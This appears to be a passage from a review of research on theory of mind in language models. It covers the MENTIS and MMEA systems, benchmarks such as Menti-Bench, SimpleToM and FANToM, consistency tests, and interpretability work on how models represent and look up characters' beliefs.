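Zhou and colleagues also ran 100 cooperative and 100 competitive simulations, with o1 as the agent and o3 as the world model. Scores rose in both, but more in the competitive ones. The researchers suggest that the agent may benefit from information about the other side's goals. The agent is instructed to use the predicted mental states to better achieve its own goal, so its higher score in a competition may come at the partner's expense. Part of the gain might also come from the extra round of revision, which the comparison agents did not have.

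### MENTIS: six stages on one scene

Fei and Zhao's system, MENTIS, goes further than S3AP by simulating the consequences of every option before choosing one. In one of their test stories, Amy wants to finish a painting tonight. She goes out to play sports with her roommate Lisa, who gets back first and drops a bulky sports bag on the chair at Amy's desk, which hides the drawing board. Lisa says she thought Amy had finished painting for the day. Earlier that week, Lisa had asked Amy not to move her gear without permission. Amy comes in with a bottle and a towel in her hands, and the question is what she should do next.

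MENTIS would handle this as follows:

1. **State parsing.** The language model writes down the physical and mental state. The bag is on the chair, the board is out of sight and Amy's hands are full. Amy wants to go on painting, Lisa wrongly thinks she has finished, and Amy shouldn't move Lisa's things without asking.
2. **Observation generation.** It writes what Amy herself can see, hear and infer. She has heard Lisa's remark, but can't see where the board is, so that entry reads "Unknown".
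3. **Action decomposition.** It splits each of six given options into a movement and a meaning. In option A, Amy puts her things down, says the painting still needs work and asks Lisa to move the bag. In option D, she moves the bag herself while Lisa stands nearby.
4. **Branch simulation.** For each option, it predicts the next physical state and the next mental state. Both A and D clear the chair. After A, Lisa also knows that Amy is still painting, while after D, Amy has broken Lisa's rule and damaged their relationship.
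5. **Value evaluation.** It scores each imagined future for physical plausibility, consistency with Amy's mental state and social appropriateness. It can also veto an option as unsafe or illegal.
6. **Decision.** Ordinary code combines the scores and picks the best option, which here should be A.

The fourth stage implements the split transition from Fei and Zhao's theory. The physical and mental predictions both start from the full present state, but neither uses the other's result. The physical prediction could be that Lisa moves the bag, while the mental prediction is that she takes offence and refuses. A final step merges the two predictions.

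### Results on Menti-Bench

Fei and Zhao built Menti-Bench to test this system. Of its 448 records, 320 are written stories, 100 use images and 28 are videos with sound. Each record has six options, one of which is correct. Annotations also give the correct present state, the person's observation and the next state after every option, which makes 2,688 next states in all.

The eight models tested are from OpenAI and Anthropic and range from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The scores are F1 averaged over the six answer letters, which here is close to the percentage of correct answers.

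| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sees only the options, not the story | 31.3 |
| Answers directly | 63.3 |
| Reasons step by step first | 74.6 |
| Reasons six times and takes the most common answer | 77.9 |
| Writes free notes on the situation first | 80.3 |
| Writes a structured state first | 82.6 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| MENTIS with physical and mental transitions predicted independently | 81.5 |
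| MENTIS without the mental part | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without the physical part | 71.4 |
| People | 98.5 |

Removing the mental part lowered the score by 12.1 points, removing the physical part by 16.5, and removing the coupling between them by 6.4. The full system scored highest with all eight models. With GPT-4.1, the weakest model, it scored 84.9, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol with six chains of reasoning. Direct answers were worse on videos than on text, while the full system did about equally well on both. With only 28 videos, this comparison is weak evidence.

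Fei and Zhao emphasise that the full system's gain over direct answers was largest in scenes about relations between people. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain was 26.4 points in those scenes and 14.0 in scenes about objects and resources. Most of this difference has little to do with modelling minds explicitly, because ordinary step-by-step reasoning already added 13.3 points in scenes about relations and only 5.0 in scenes about objects and resources. The full system's gains over six chains of reasoning were much closer, at 7.7 and 5.8 points respectively.

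### Where the simulation goes wrong

To locate the remaining errors, Fei and Zhao replaced the output of one stage at a time with the annotators' version and ran the later stages as usual, using only GPT-5.6 Sol. If the score rises a lot, the replaced stage was responsible for many errors. The annotators hadn't split the options into movement and meaning, so for that stage Fei and Zhao used the options as originally worded.

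| What they replaced or skipped | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | – |
| Split of each action into movement and meaning (skipped) | 91.4 | 0.7 |
| What the person observes | 92.4 | 1.7 |
| Present state | 93.5 | 2.8 |
| Next states after each option | 94.2 | 3.5 |
| All four | 97.0 | 6.3 |

The four separate gains add up to 8.7, more than the 6.3 from all four changes together, because errors carry over from one stage to the next. If the first stage misses Lisa's rule about her gear, the fourth won't predict that she minds when Amy moves the bag. Correcting either stage may fix the answer.

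Fei and Zhao conclude that predicting how the situation changes is the largest bottleneck, ahead of describing how it is now. This is plausible, since a story states much of the present but the model has to imagine the future. ParaToMi's questions cover only events that the story has already told, which may explain why Zhou and colleagues found most errors in the record itself.

The ranking is fragile, however. The difference between correcting the next states and correcting the present state is 0.7 points, or about three of the 448 records. The annotators' next states can also reveal the answer. In Amy's story, the next state for option D mentions the broken rule and the harm to the friendship, which leaves little to judge at the scoring stage. Some of the gain credited to better simulation may therefore come from the annotators' judgment of which option is best.

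### A model of one person's history

MENTIS predicts a single step, but how someone reacts often depends on what happened before. If Ben has hidden Ann's things as a joke several times, she may see an empty table as another prank. *Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang and Tong, 2026) presents MMEA, a system meant to track such a history. For each event, a language model writes the interpretations the person might have, usually at most three, such as "Ben tidied up" and "Ben is teasing me", and gives each a probability. It scores 40 mental factors under each interpretation, predicts what the person would do, and averages the predictions, weighted by probability.

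Wang and Tong set many of the numbers by hand. Each mental factor's score is 35% how the person sees the situation, 30% what she thinks about it, 10% her will to act and 25% a general psychological assessment. They keep the third weight low so that her visible actions don't dominate the inference. Inverse planning does nearly the opposite and treats actions as the main evidence. Past events fade with time at a rate that depends on their importance θ, between 0 and 1:

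weight = θ × exp(−days ÷ (3 + 57 × θ))

After 30 days, an event of importance 1 keeps 61% of its original weight and one of importance 0.1 keeps about 3%. These values are justified by psychological theory, including Buddhist accounts of the mind, rather than by measurements of how people's reactions fade.

Wang and Tong tested MMEA on 20 sets of 71 questions from DynToM, a test of how mental states change over a series of events. MMEA answered 96.5% correctly, against 84.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the four language models they compared. On questions about why a mental state changed, the scores were 97.5% and 43.8%. But MMEA also relies on a language model, which the paper doesn't name, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from MMEA's design and how much from that model.

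### Is a written mental state necessary?

Fei and Zhao say their results prove that explicit mental modelling is necessary for predicting human decisions. Their formal argument shows only that a predictor needs information about mental states, which it might keep in some other form. To show that the modelling must be explicit, the experiments would have to rule out those other forms.

Removing the mental part of MENTIS doesn't test this, because the scoring stage works from the written state, observation, action and predicted outcome, without the original story. Without the mental entries, that stage loses most of the story's information about Lisa's mistaken belief. A model that reasons step by step has no separate mental record either, but it can still read the story. It scores 74.6, about the same as MENTIS without the mental part and better than MENTIS without the physical part. A pipeline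 built around two records performs badly when one is missing, but that is little evidence about systems with another design. MMEA shows the same pattern. On one of Wang and Tong's own tests, removing the entries for a person's attachments and for her fixed interpretations of events and rules cut its accuracy from 95.0% to 62.0%, well below the 73.8% that Gemini 3.8 Flash reached without any of MMEA's components.

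The comparison with six chains of reasoning is better evidence, because those models had the whole story. MENTIS beat them by 10 points on average. Fei and Zhao conclude that extra computing can't explain this advantage, but they didn't match the amount of computing. With six options, MENTIS makes twelve predictions of next states, and it also parses the story, works out the observation and scores the results. The paper doesn't report how many queries or tokens each system used. All the main runs used medium reasoning effort, so they don't show how well a model would do if it reasoned for longer. Du and colleagues' result does suggest that a written state can help without extra computing, at least in weaker models.

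Another difficulty is that Fei and Zhao's team decided which answers counted as correct. They adapted stories from existing tests or wrote new ones, and designed the wrong options to differ in physical feasibility, fit with beliefs and intentions, or social acceptability. MENTIS scores the options by nearly the same criteria, which gives it an advantage on this test that it might not have elsewhere.

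The annotators chose the "uniquely defensible best action" as the correct answer and corrected or rewrote ambiguous cases, which helps explain why people score 98.5. The answers don't record what anyone did, and a real Amy might be tired and just move the bag. Menti-Bench therefore measures whether a system agrees with the annotators about sensible and polite behaviour, which is related to predicting human decisions but easier to define.

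Other models do well on simpler tests without a written state. Du and colleagues report that GPT-5, with no added world model, scored 98.3% on ToMi, 96.0% on Hi-ToM and 93.7% on ExploreToM. Sahin and colleagues found that models can track a mismatch between a belief and the world in their internal activations. On Menti-Bench, the advantage of MENTIS over six chains of reasoning ranged from 7.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 11.7 for GPT-4.1. A 7.1-point gain is still substantial for a strong model, but it is no reason to think that later models will always need the structure.

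In their ethics discussion, Fei and Zhao make the more modest claim that writing out mental variables improves predictions and lets people check how the system reached them. Their results on Menti-Bench support the first part, that predictions improve. To test whether a separate mental record is necessary, researchers would have to give a model without one the same story and as much computing as MENTIS, then compare both systems' predictions with what real people went on to do.

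## Whether language models reason consistently from beliefs to actions and back

Most of the tests so far score each answer separately. A model could correctly answer that Ann thinks her mug is on the table, wrongly predict that she will open the cabinet to get it, and still get half marks. If it reasoned from a single causal model of her mind, the two answers would have to be consistent.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that a causal theory of minds, of the kind theory-theory describes, should have three properties. It is coherent if it combines beliefs, desires and the cost of acting by the same rules in every case. It is abstract if those rules carry over to new subject matter, so that an observer who can predict Ann's search for a mug can also predict her search for a parking space. It is consistent if a belief inferred from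 an action would in turn predict that action.

A theory can be abstract and consistent without being human-like. A model that always predicted that people would pursue what they dislike could have both properties, but it would be wrong about nearly everyone.

### Boxes of fruit and film screenings

Muchovej and colleagues built ContainerWorld to test coherence. In it, a character named Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The model must predict which container he will open. There are nine combinations of beliefs, three of desires and nine of actual contents, which makes 243 versions of the scenario.

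Jason should open the box unless he thinks it holds only fruit he dislikes and the basket holds some he likes. This exception applies in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so a program that always answers "box" is right 85% of the time. The real contents should make no difference, because he doesn't know them.

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a program that weighs beliefs, desires and effort, and with those of simpler programs that leave some of these out. GPT-4o agreed best with the full program. It also matched the full program better than a program that always answers "box" did, so it must sometimes have predicted that Jason, the character in the scenarios, would cross the room when he had reason to. They took this as evidence that GPT-4o may be coherent.

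MovieWorld replaces the containers with two screenings at a foreign film festival, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. The films are action, romance or action-romance, and the character doesn't speak the local language, so they can't ask which is which. Waiting replaces walking, and each version matches one in ContainerWorld. GPT-4o's answers again matched the full program best, but less closely than in ContainerWorld, and the next-best match was a program that ignores beliefs.

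A model with abstract rules should give matching answers in the two worlds. GPT-4o's answers matched well only for beliefs:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
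| Desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |

The two worlds are not quite equivalent, however. Jason can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch just the action in an action-romance, and might sensibly wait 90 minutes for a pure action film. A reasoner who chose to wait in that case, but otherwise chose alike in both worlds, would have a correlation of 0.78 for actions instead of 1. If the reasoner also refused to wait for a mixed film, the correlation would drop to 0.41, below GPT-4o's score. The correlation doesn't show whether GPT-4o was making such distinctions or just answering erratically.

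The low figure for desires has another possible explanation. If Jason thinks the box beside him holds both fruits, his opening it doesn't show which he likes, and a model has to rely on what people usually like. Many people like both apples and oranges, but fewer may like both action and romance, so a model could reasonably give different answers in the two worlds.

The high figure for beliefs may overstate how well GPT-4o reasons about them, because the prompts for these questions also gave the real contents of the containers or the real genres. If a model repeated these as the character's beliefs, its answers would be perfectly correlated across the worlds even though it was making the mistake that false-belief tests are designed to detect.

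### From the action back to the mind

GPT-4o might have had separate theories for fruit and for films, each coherent on its own, so Muchovej and colleagues tested consistency within each world in two ways. In the stricter test, they applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's action predictions to calculate which beliefs and desires it should infer from each action, then correlated these with what it inferred when asked directly.

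The more lenient test only required a model to infer a mental state from an action and then predict the same action from that mental state. Suppose Jason walks to the basket and a model infers that he likes oranges and thinks the box is full of them. The model fails if it then predicts, from that belief and desire, that he will open the box.

GPT-4o fell short of the ceiling on both tests in both worlds. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its action predictions are unrelated to its inferences about minds, but falling short doesn't justify so strong a claim. The ceiling may also have been impossible to reach. No desire explains why Jason would cross the room if he thinks both fruits are right beside him. Such cases make up 5 of the 18 combinations of beliefs and actions. Unless the researchers left them out, a flawless reasoner would score only 72% on the lenient test for desires. This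 problem doesn't arise when a model infers beliefs and desires together, because some combination always explains the walk.

The researchers ran these tests in November 2024, using only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expected other models to perform similarly, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the tests with a 2026 model. The study is more useful as a test design than as evidence about current systems.

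BigToM, an earlier test introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023), also has questions in both directions. The researchers started from a causal diagram linking what a person perceives, believes, wants and does, used GPT-4 to fill it in with everyday stories, and then chose which parts to reveal. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. A forward belief question states whether Noor saw the swap and asks what she thinks is in the pitcher. A forward action question asks what she will do, so the model has to work out her belief first.

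A backward question gives the action and asks for the belief. Mei, a pearl diver, spots an oyster that she believes contains a pearl. An octopus opens the oyster, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives to collect the oyster. The expected answer is that she still believes it contains a pearl, since otherwise she would have no reason to dive. To answer correctly, a model has to infer both what she believes and whether she saw the octopus.

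Each story has one version in which the person notices the change and one in which she doesn't. When the story didn't state the person's first belief, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered correctly for both versions in 97% of forward belief questions, 79% of forward action questions and 40% of backward questions. One worked example raised the action score to 98% but the backward score only to 53%.

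People also found the backward questions hard. They answered 82% correctly when the person had noticed the change and 72% when she hadn't, while GPT-4 without an example scored 86% and 53%. Gandhi and colleagues think people made mistakes because an action often leaves doubt about what the person saw. Models therefore shouldn't be expected to match the answer key perfectly on backward questions, and one that gave sensible probabilities would be more useful than one that always picked the expected answer.

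### Stating a belief without using it

In BigToM, GPT-4 did slightly worse on actions than on beliefs. *SimpleToM* found a much wider gap by removing the words that point to a belief. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models, and kept only those that three human checkers all judged valid. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story never mentions what she sees or thinks. A model has to answer three questions:

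1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, and a later version of the paper includes GPT-5. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Awareness | Next action | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
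| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15% is lower than guessing would produce, so GPT-4o must usually have judged Mary by the mould she didn't know about. The question partly allows this, because "reasonable" could mean reasonable given all the facts, and buying mouldy chips is not. The question about her next action doesn't have this ambiguity, and most models did poorly on it too.

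Asking models to think step by step helped only a little. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the neighbour's safety and concluded that he would keep his distance and call animal control, though he could not have known about the snake.

Reminding a model of its own answer to the awareness question worked far better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then predicted 96.9% of actions and 84.1% of judgments correctly. GPT-4o improved to 82.8% on actions but only 42.2% on judgments. The models could use the belief much more often when reminded of it, which fits the gains from written records of mental states.

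The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests three possible explanations for such a gap. A model may lack the ability, may have it but not use it unprompted, or may represent the belief without connecting it to its choice of action. The success of reminders favours the second explanation. Models may also use what they have learned about beliefs only when a question looks like a theory-of-mind test, and a story about a supermarket does not look like one.

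Small models still show the gap. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on actions, and a reminder raised its action score to 63.2%. Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so results also depend on how researchers pose and score the questions. Giving Llama a solved example raised its action score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%, so improvement in one use of a belief didn't carry over to another.

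The same study found that giving models the correct mental states in writing is sometimes not enough. Even with tables of these states on DynToM, Qwen2.5-7B, the best of the three models, answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly. The study doesn't cover frontier models, but *DialToM* (2026) notes that on RecToM, another 2026 test, frontier models also track mental states better than they use them to predict behaviour.

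### Using beliefs in a game

Games can test whether a model uses its beliefs about someone without requiring it to report them. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to its opponent's and did better than the human players.

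In the study's other game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player over 150 rounds. GPT-5 earned about as much as people, and older models earned much less. Asking the older models to predict the employer's choice before making their own raised their earnings considerably.

That improvement is less impressive than it looks. With the new prompt, DeepSeek's average payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1, but its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, though its predictions were worse than chance. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer well. Players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive. GPT-5's results in rock-paper-scissors are better evidence because it had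 to adapt to opponents of different depths.

Results from other settings are less encouraging. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that process both images and text on a task that required them to coordinate through nonverbal signals. Telling a model to reason about others to a particular depth didn't reliably change what it did. Most models failed to send signals that pointed consistently in one direction, and partners often failed to act on clear ones. GPT-5's success in a game with three possible moves is therefore weak evidence of how well models in general would coordinate with someone nonverbally.

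### Agreement between answers about one conversation

FANToM, a test by Kim and colleagues, checks whether a model's answers about one conversation agree with each other. In the conversation, someone leaves, the others share some information, and the absent person returns. The questions cover what each person believes about that information, who could answer a question about it and who has had access to it. Their formats include yes/no, multiple choice, lists of names and free answers.

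All these questions depend on who was present at what time, so FANToM's strict score requires every answer in a set to be right. This penalises scattered errors heavily. If a model had a 92% chance of answering each of five questions correctly, and its errors were independent, it would pass only about 66% of the sets.

In 2023, GPT-4 had the best strict score of any model, 12.3%, compared with 87.5% for people. A rerun in 2026 used 174 of the 870 sets, sampled to keep the original mix of difficulty and length. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 60%.

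The rerun also graded answers differently, using a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano. Kim and colleagues used text matching and a measure of similarity in meaning, which can misjudge free-form answers. Some of the rise from 12.3% may therefore come from more accurate or more lenient grading. The human score also comes from the original grading. With only 174 sets, GPT-5.5's score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between it and the human score.

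The models did better when a question offered specific options than when they had to list everyone who knew something. People did about equally well in every format, as we would expect if they relied on the same understanding of the conversation for every question.

Two kinds of error stood out. In one, a model treats latecomers to a conversation as knowing what was said before they arrived. For example, Josue describes volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins the conversation afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story.

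The other error is to demand explicit proof that somebody has taken something in. In one example, Tatianna explains how she uses her own hardships to help others, and Cash is there to hear Jada praise her for it. GPT-5.5 was too cautious to accept this as evidence that Cash had taken it in. It made this mistake mostly in lists, where it tended to leave people out. Because the two errors are opposites, telling a model to be more cautious might fix the first and worsen the second.

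### When the expected answer is open to dispute

Some of the remaining failures in FANToM may be correct answers marked wrong. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves, and later Nina comes in and says she is back. Collin greets her as Elena. The test question is what Collin believes about Nina's knowledge of the tradition. According to the answer key, he believes she doesn't know it, because she wasn't there when he explained it.

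A model answered that Collin believes she does know, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. That answer is at least as good as the key's, which is based only on who was in the room and not on whom Collin thought he was talking to. The story's author may have mixed up the names, but a reader can't tell. Under the strict score, the model fails the whole set because of this one answer.

Other tests have similar problems. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of BigToM's items contain errors of common sense. Gu and colleagues point to one in which a man showing a documentary with a projector doesn't notice that the power is out. As models approach human scores, such items make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Asking a model for its reasoning could help graders tell whether it read the story differently or failed to track beliefs.

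### Small changes and shortcuts

A model can also give the right answer without reasoning about mental states. The psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed two requirements for a valid test of theory of mind. The test should require the test-taker to separate another person's mental state from its own, and no simpler process should be able to produce the right answer. When Ullman made the bag of popcorn in the standard story transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave the usual answer, even though the person could now see inside. This suggests that the standard story didn't meet the second requirement when used to test GPT-3.5.

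Ullman's published examples may since have entered models' training data. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) therefore uses new stories written on the same principles. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes "nike shoes" on it himself and then reads the label. Claude with its reasoning switched off answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but changed its answer when asked why.

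With reasoning switched on, Claude got full marks on ten of the fourteen altered questions, where it had averaged 70% without reasoning. It scored zero on the other four, as did DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini, and GPT-5 got only partial credit on two of them. In one of these four, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu will look on the chest. But if the flower is in plain view on the suitcase, Adu will presumably see it after walking in.

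De Haan and colleagues think these questions are easy only for someone who can picture the room. They conclude that reasoning helps models find answers they could already reach more reliably, but doesn't give them a new kind of social reasoning. The errors resemble the transparent-bag errors that researchers traced to physical reasoning in 2024.

Claude's answer about the flower shows a tendency to see false beliefs where there are none, a tendency that raises scores on standard tests. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) measured it in 17 open models, using 192 versions of 12 stories in which someone moves an object. The owner sees the move in half the versions. Larger models did better when the owner had missed the move but worse when she had seen it, so a test with only false-belief stories would have shown only the improvement.

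The word "thinks" accounts for some of this. Suppose Ann watches Ben move her mug. A model was more likely to make a mistake when completing a sentence like "Ann thinks the mug is in the ..." than one like "Ann goes to get the mug from the ...". When Ann had missed the move, "thinks" made the model more likely to answer correctly. A speaker who knows that Ann is right would usually say that she "knows" where the mug is, so "thinks" often implies that she is mistaken. Models seem to have learned this pattern from text and to follow it even when the story makes clear that she is right.

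### Whether such errors rule out a theory of mind

Ullman argues in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that researchers should start out sceptical and give outlying failures more weight than a high average score. This makes sense if the shortcut behind a failure also produced the successes. But people take shortcuts too. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that the word "thinks" shifts people's answers in a similar way, and that adults also find the true-belief stories somewhat harder, though the difference is much larger in models. They don't think the bias shows that models lack genuine theory of mind, since it could interfere with real reasoning about beliefs.

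*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and models on everyday cause and effect, and found that small, seemingly irrelevant changes of wording caused both to make errors that were hard to predict. If a strict reading of Ullman's rule implies that models don't understand causes, it would imply the same about people.

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) argues that a model may fail a theory-of-mind test because it missed something the story leaves unstated, not because it lacks theory of mind. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports a related conclusion from 2025, that language models take in the world differently from people, so we should expect them to show theory of mind differently too.

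These arguments make a convincing case that no single wrong answer is decisive. They work less well against the consistency tests, which compare a model's answers with each other and so don't depend on a human answer key. Even a model with an unusual theory of minds should not contradict itself. A human comparison would still help, because people may contradict themselves too, and Muchovej and colleagues don't report how consistently people answer the same questions.

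Whether an error is human-like also matters less to someone who relies on the prediction. If a shopping assistant correctly infers that Mary hasn't noticed the mould but predicts that she will report it anyway, the assistant has no reason to warn her.

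## How belief tracking is represented inside language models

A wrong prediction about what Mary will do doesn't show where the model's reasoning failed. Researchers can try to find out by examining the calculation inside an open model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a name near the start of a story can affect the answer at the end.

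Researchers make three separate claims about beliefs in these activations, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Someone can read information about a belief from the activations. To show this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, and check that it works on new stories and beats probes trained on meaningless labels.
2. The model uses that information. This takes a causal intervention, in which researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes as predicted.
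3. One mechanism serves many social tasks. Disabling it should then harm all of those tasks, and harm them more than unrelated ones.

### Reading a belief from the activations

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B stories from BigToM, including the one about Noor, whose coworker swaps her oat milk for almond milk. Each story was followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." One set of probes was used to predict from a single attention head whether the statement was true according to Noor, and another set was used to predict whether it was actually true.

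Probes could recover the facts from many attention heads. They could not recover Noor's belief from most heads, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they identified it correctly more than 80% of the time.

A probe couldn't do this just by detecting the word "not" in "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk". That word makes the statement about oat milk true for Noor and the one about almond milk false, so detecting it would give only 50% accuracy. The activations must already combine what she saw with what the statement says. But they don't have to represent a mind, because a rule such as "after 'does not see', the first milk mentioned is the right one" would produce the same labels.

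A flexible enough probe may also learn a pattern by itself. In 2019, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* proposed the standard check, which is to assign random labels to words and see how well the same kind of probe learns them. The probe's score is how much better it does on the real labels than on the random ones.

*CARD* (2026) applied a similar check to models that process images and text. Its belief probes scored 98.1% and 100%, against 47.6% and 50.7% with shuffled labels. Rewording the prompt still did not get the models to choose actions that depended on the belief. SimpleToM found a comparable gap between stating a belief and predicting an action, but in *CARD* the belief was readable inside the model. Shuffled labels can't rule out every word pattern, and *CARD* notes that a probe might simply detect an added clause saying that the person doesn't know something.

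*Agentic Large Language Models* describes research that found that belief representations improve with model size and with training to follow instructions. Models' representations of the facts were fairly stable, but their representations of another person's beliefs shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt. The fragility in models' answers therefore also appears in their activations.

### Steering the answer

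To test whether the model uses the information the probes detect, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations of the most informative heads in a chosen direction. Random directions had almost no effect. The most effective direction was the one a probe associated with "true according to the character, false in fact". The table shows accuracy on questions about what a character believes.

| Model | Steering | Character missed the change | Character saw it | Both versions right |
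|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | Towards a false belief | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Towards a false belief | 74% | 63% | 38% |

These results show that the direction affects the answer. Steering also made Mistral better at telling the two situations apart, but it hardly did so for DeepSeek. DeepSeek mostly became more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, which makes it more accurate when she is mistaken and less accurate when she isn't.

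The direction partly carried over to other questions. Mistral's accuracy in predicting the action of a character who had missed the change rose from 30% to 40%. Its accuracy in inferring a character's belief from an action rose from 22% to 38% for false beliefs but fell from 91% to 73% for true beliefs.

Steering a model along one direction can have many effects at once. Chulo and Joshi (2026, *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*) steered the small model Gemma-3-4B and raised its accuracy on BigToM's belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Activations that their probes associated with perceiving emotion rose, while those associated with questioning fell. They conclude that emotional understanding, not analytical reasoning, produces the improvement. That seems premature, since the emotional activations may be a side effect, and if they kept BigToM's two answer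 options, guessing would score 50%, which is higher than the steered model's accuracy.

### The lookback mechanism

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) gives a much more detailed account of how a model gets from story to answer. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee". When asked what she believes the bottle contains, it should answer "unknown", unless the story says that she can observe Bob.

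They call the mechanism a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half attached to the coat and the other half in the owner's pocket. The model reads the story before the question, so it can't know which fact it will need. It labels each fact and later uses a copy of the label to find it. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the steps are as follows:

1. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. Carla is the second character, the cup the second container and coffee the second drink.
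2. It copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", next to that drink's own ID. This binds the character, object and state together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the last token before the answer. Attention heads match these to the copies at "coffee" and bring back the ID "second drink", but not yet the word. This is the binding lookback.
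4. The model uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and brings it to the last token. This is the answer lookback.

To test their account, the researchers ran the model on two stories, copied some activations from the second run into the same places in the first, and checked whether the first run's answer changed as predicted. Each experiment used 80 cases.

In one experiment, the second story reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, so that Carla filled her cup first, with tea. Copying the last token's activations from this story into the original after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in every case. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which was not the correct answer to either story. These activations evidently represented "the first drink", which was beer in the original story.

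| Activations copied into Bob and Carla's story | Layers where the swap worked | New answer | What the activations contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | After 56 | Tea | The answer itself |
| Last token | 34 to 52 | Beer | The ID of the drink to look up |
| Both drinks, from a story with the two sentences reversed | 33 to 38 | Beer | The IDs bound to each drink |
| Characters and containers, with the drinks held fixed | 20 to 34 | Beer | The original ordering IDs |

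The model uses another lookback for visibility. If the story says that Carla can observe Bob's actions, the model gives that sentence an ID and later uses it to retrieve information about Bob. The researchers copied activations from a story in which Carla could see Bob into one in which she couldn't. In layers 10 to 23, copying only the activations at the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. After layer 31, copying only those at the question and answer tokens had the same effect. In the layers between, neither swap worked alone, but copying both together did, as expected if the copies of the ID in the two places have to match. The model probably retrieves Bob's ordering ID, though this can't be confirmed using stories with just two characters.

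Prakash and colleagues also report finding the mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, and on BigToM's stories. The evidence for the second claim is strong because the account predicted an answer that neither story would normally produce. But the mechanism is a general way of looking things up, and could equally find which shelf holds which book. In the main experiments, the story also states who can observe whom, so the model doesn't have to infer this from details such as an open door or a glass cabinet.

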